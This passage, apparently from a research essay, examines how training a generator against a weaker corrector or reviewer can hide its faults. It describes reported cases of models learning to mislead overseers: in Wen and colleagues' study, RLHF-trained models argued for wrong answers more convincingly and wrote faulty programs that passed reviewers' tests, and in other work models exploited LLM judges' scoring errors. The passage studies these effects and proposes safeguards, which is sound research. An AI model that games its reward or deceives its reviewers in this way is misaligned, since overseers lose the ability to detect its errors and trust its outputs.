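The last row is the most relevant because it pairs a version of Llama2-70B with a 13B corrector. Its figures are the same in the first and fifth versions of the paper, but the paper is inconsistent about the training data. The results list a 13B corrector, while the accompanying note describes Alpaca 7B answers that a 7B corrector rewrote. If the note applies to this row too, the large model learned from corrections of a small model's answers, and the experiment shows less about correcting a strong generator.

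Aligner was trained on corrections from people and stronger models, so training the 70B model directly on those corrections would show whether the small corrector added anything.

Harmlessness rose much more than helpfulness. Ji and colleagues point out that a model can become safer simply by refusing, and they attribute the losses in helpfulness under RLHF and DPO to cautious, uninformative answers. Preference training may make this worse because it rewards whatever distinguishes the corrected answer from the original. If corrected answers are usually a little more cautious than the originals, the generator can learn to be much more cautious than any of the corrected answers.

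*Constitutional AI* (2022), by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, is a well-known example of training a model on its own revisions. The model answered harmful requests, criticised its answers using written principles, and revised those answers. The researchers trained the model on the revisions. They then had a model judge which of two answers better followed a principle, and used those judgments as the reward for reinforcement learning. The model corrected itself, so the paper did not test correction by a weaker model.

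Ji and colleagues also tried the revision prompts without any training. GPT-4's helpfulness rose by 20.0% and its harmlessness by 9.7%, while Llama2-13B-Chat's harmlessness rose by 27.4% and its helpfulness fell by 0.5%.

Many recent methods keep the written criteria but leave out the rewriting. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, studied one such method for medical, legal and financial questions. Each question has its own list of weighted criteria, a judge model marks which ones an answer meets, and the weighted total becomes the reward. Because the judge only scores answers, its bad wording can't enter the training data, but the generator can learn to exploit its scoring errors.

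### How a corrector can hide a worsening generator

A good corrector makes a bad generator harder to notice. When the generator's accuracy falls, accuracy after correction falls by only 1 − f − b times as much. With f = 0.9 and b = 0.01, a drop in the generator's accuracy from 95% to 80% lowers the final accuracy only from 98.6% to 97.2%. If training rewards only the corrected output, it does little to discourage the generator from making faults that the corrector will remove.

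A study from another domain, climate modelling, shows this happening. Chapman, Schreck and Sha (2026), in *Hard conservation correctors can hide a degrading model when training autoregressive emulators*, trained a neural network to simulate the atmosphere. A corrector multiplied the predicted rain and snow by whatever factor made the global water budget balance, and training measured the error after this step. If the network predicted half as much precipitation everywhere, the corrector doubled it and the training error stayed the same. For a precipitation field P, a corrector C and any positive number α,

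C(αP) = C(P).

Training on the corrected output therefore could not detect a uniform error in the amount of precipitation.

Over 18 passes through the training data, the required correction grew from 2.4% to 24.1%. The raw prediction went from 4.0% to 19.8% too low, while the corrected prediction improved from 1.7% to 0.5% too low. The water budget balanced throughout, so the standard check showed no problem.

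Chapman and colleagues then compared four versions of the training. When they trained on corrected output without a penalty for imbalance, the required correction rose to 60–70% within one pass, then partly receded. It stayed near zero if they added the penalty, measured the error before correction, or did both. They ran each version once and did not show that the corrected predictions got worse.

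This corrector applied an exact formula, whereas a language model's corrections are imperfect, so applying the result to alignment is an inference. An imperfect corrector would let some of the generator's faults through, so training would put some pressure on the generator to reduce them. In either case, a simple safeguard is for the developer to score the generator's raw outputs as well as the corrected ones and track how much the corrector has to change.

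Translation researchers already train in a similar way. The model in *PEGRL* (2026) writes drafts and then post-edits them, and each draft's reward is the average reward of its post-edits. A bad draft that is easy to repair can therefore receive as high a reward as a good one. The method may still produce better drafts, but measuring this requires scoring them before post-editing.

### Generators that learn what the reviewer misses

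Rewarding a generator for passing review creates a different danger, because training can reduce the errors the reviewer catches without reducing the ones it misses. Suppose a generator makes 50 errors of each of two kinds, and the reviewer catches 90% of the first kind and 10% of the second. The reviewer catches 50 errors and misses 50. If training leaves 5 errors of the first kind and 55 of the second, the total falls from 100 to 60. The generator seems far better because the reviewer now catches only 10 errors, but it still misses 50.

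Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether ordinary training has this effect on human reviewers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the question-answering model, they tried two reward models, one based on general user preferences and one on people's judgments of similar arguments. They rewarded the programming model when its programs passed the two simplest tests, because reviewers in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

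People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. They had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. The last two columns cover questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
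| Questions, judgments of arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Accuracy hardly improved in any of the three cases. In a pipeline where people flag faults, the second row means that t, the share of faults they catch, fell from 59% to 35%.

The reviewers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not being lazy. The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and wrote faulty programs that were harder to read but passed the reviewers' tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, accuracy improved and wrong outputs misled people far less often. The problem was therefore probably the flawed reward, not reinforcement learning itself.

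The models were small by current standards, and reviewers with more time would probably have caught more. The study also didn't vary the reviewers' ability, so it can't show how much worse a weaker reviewer would do.

Newer experiments find similar problems when language models do the reviewing. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained small judges to imitate a larger reference judge, then trained other models to score well with the small judges. When the small judges scored answers without reasoning first, their scores rose while the reference judge's scores eventually fell. When they reasoned first, both they and the reference judge gave high scores, but only because the models had learned to produce answers that misled the reference judge too. One of these models, Llama 3.1 8B, is much weaker than the reference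 judge, so using a stronger reviewer doesn't guarantee that this won't happen. Adding a second judge may not help either, because the same answers may mislead both.

Plesner and colleagues report a more encouraging result. Two inexpensive ways of choosing a judge produced models that scored, on average, only 1 to 3 points below those trained with the best judge they tried. But nearly all the judges were larger than the models being trained, which had at most 8 billion parameters, so the result offers little support for using a weaker reviewer. When Qwen3 8B was the judge, the trained models scored worse than before training, even though its verdicts on difficult medical questions agreed with the reference judges about as often as those of Gemma 4 26B, one of the most successful judges. A judge's agreement with reference judges on a fixed set of answers therefore does not show how reliable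 it will be when a model is trained against it.

The kind of mistake a judge makes helps explain these differences. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and found that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a generator can learn to trigger can stop its progress or make it collapse, even if they are rare at first. In one study they describe, a weak judge graded medical answers during training. Among the criteria it newly credited, the share it credited wrongly rose from 39% to 65%. A strong judge showed no such trend. Most of this evidence comes from maths problems and from one family of models, Qwen.

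### Why post-editing records can't test this

The error rates in ordinary post-editing data come from translation systems that were not trained against the people correcting them. Some of their errors read well, but those errors were not selected to get past a particular editor. In the automatic post-editing contests, the generator was fixed before the correctors saw its drafts. A reviewer who catches 70% of errors under these conditions might catch far fewer after the generator has trained on that reviewer's approval.

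Experiments that train translation systems on automatic quality scores come closer. In *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (2024), a quality estimation model supplied the reward, and in some runs the reward kept rising while translation quality fell. A modified training method greatly reduced the problem in most cases. *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (2021) rewarded high scores on the learned metric BLEURT. BLEU fell in three of four language pairs, but human raters tended to find that the new translations conveyed the source's meaning better and more completely.

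These experiments test whether a translation system can exploit an automatic score. To test whether a system can also exploit human editors, researchers could train one to produce drafts that post-editors change as little as possible. A separate group of bilingual judges, with more time and no influence on the training, would then count the errors that the post-editors missed.
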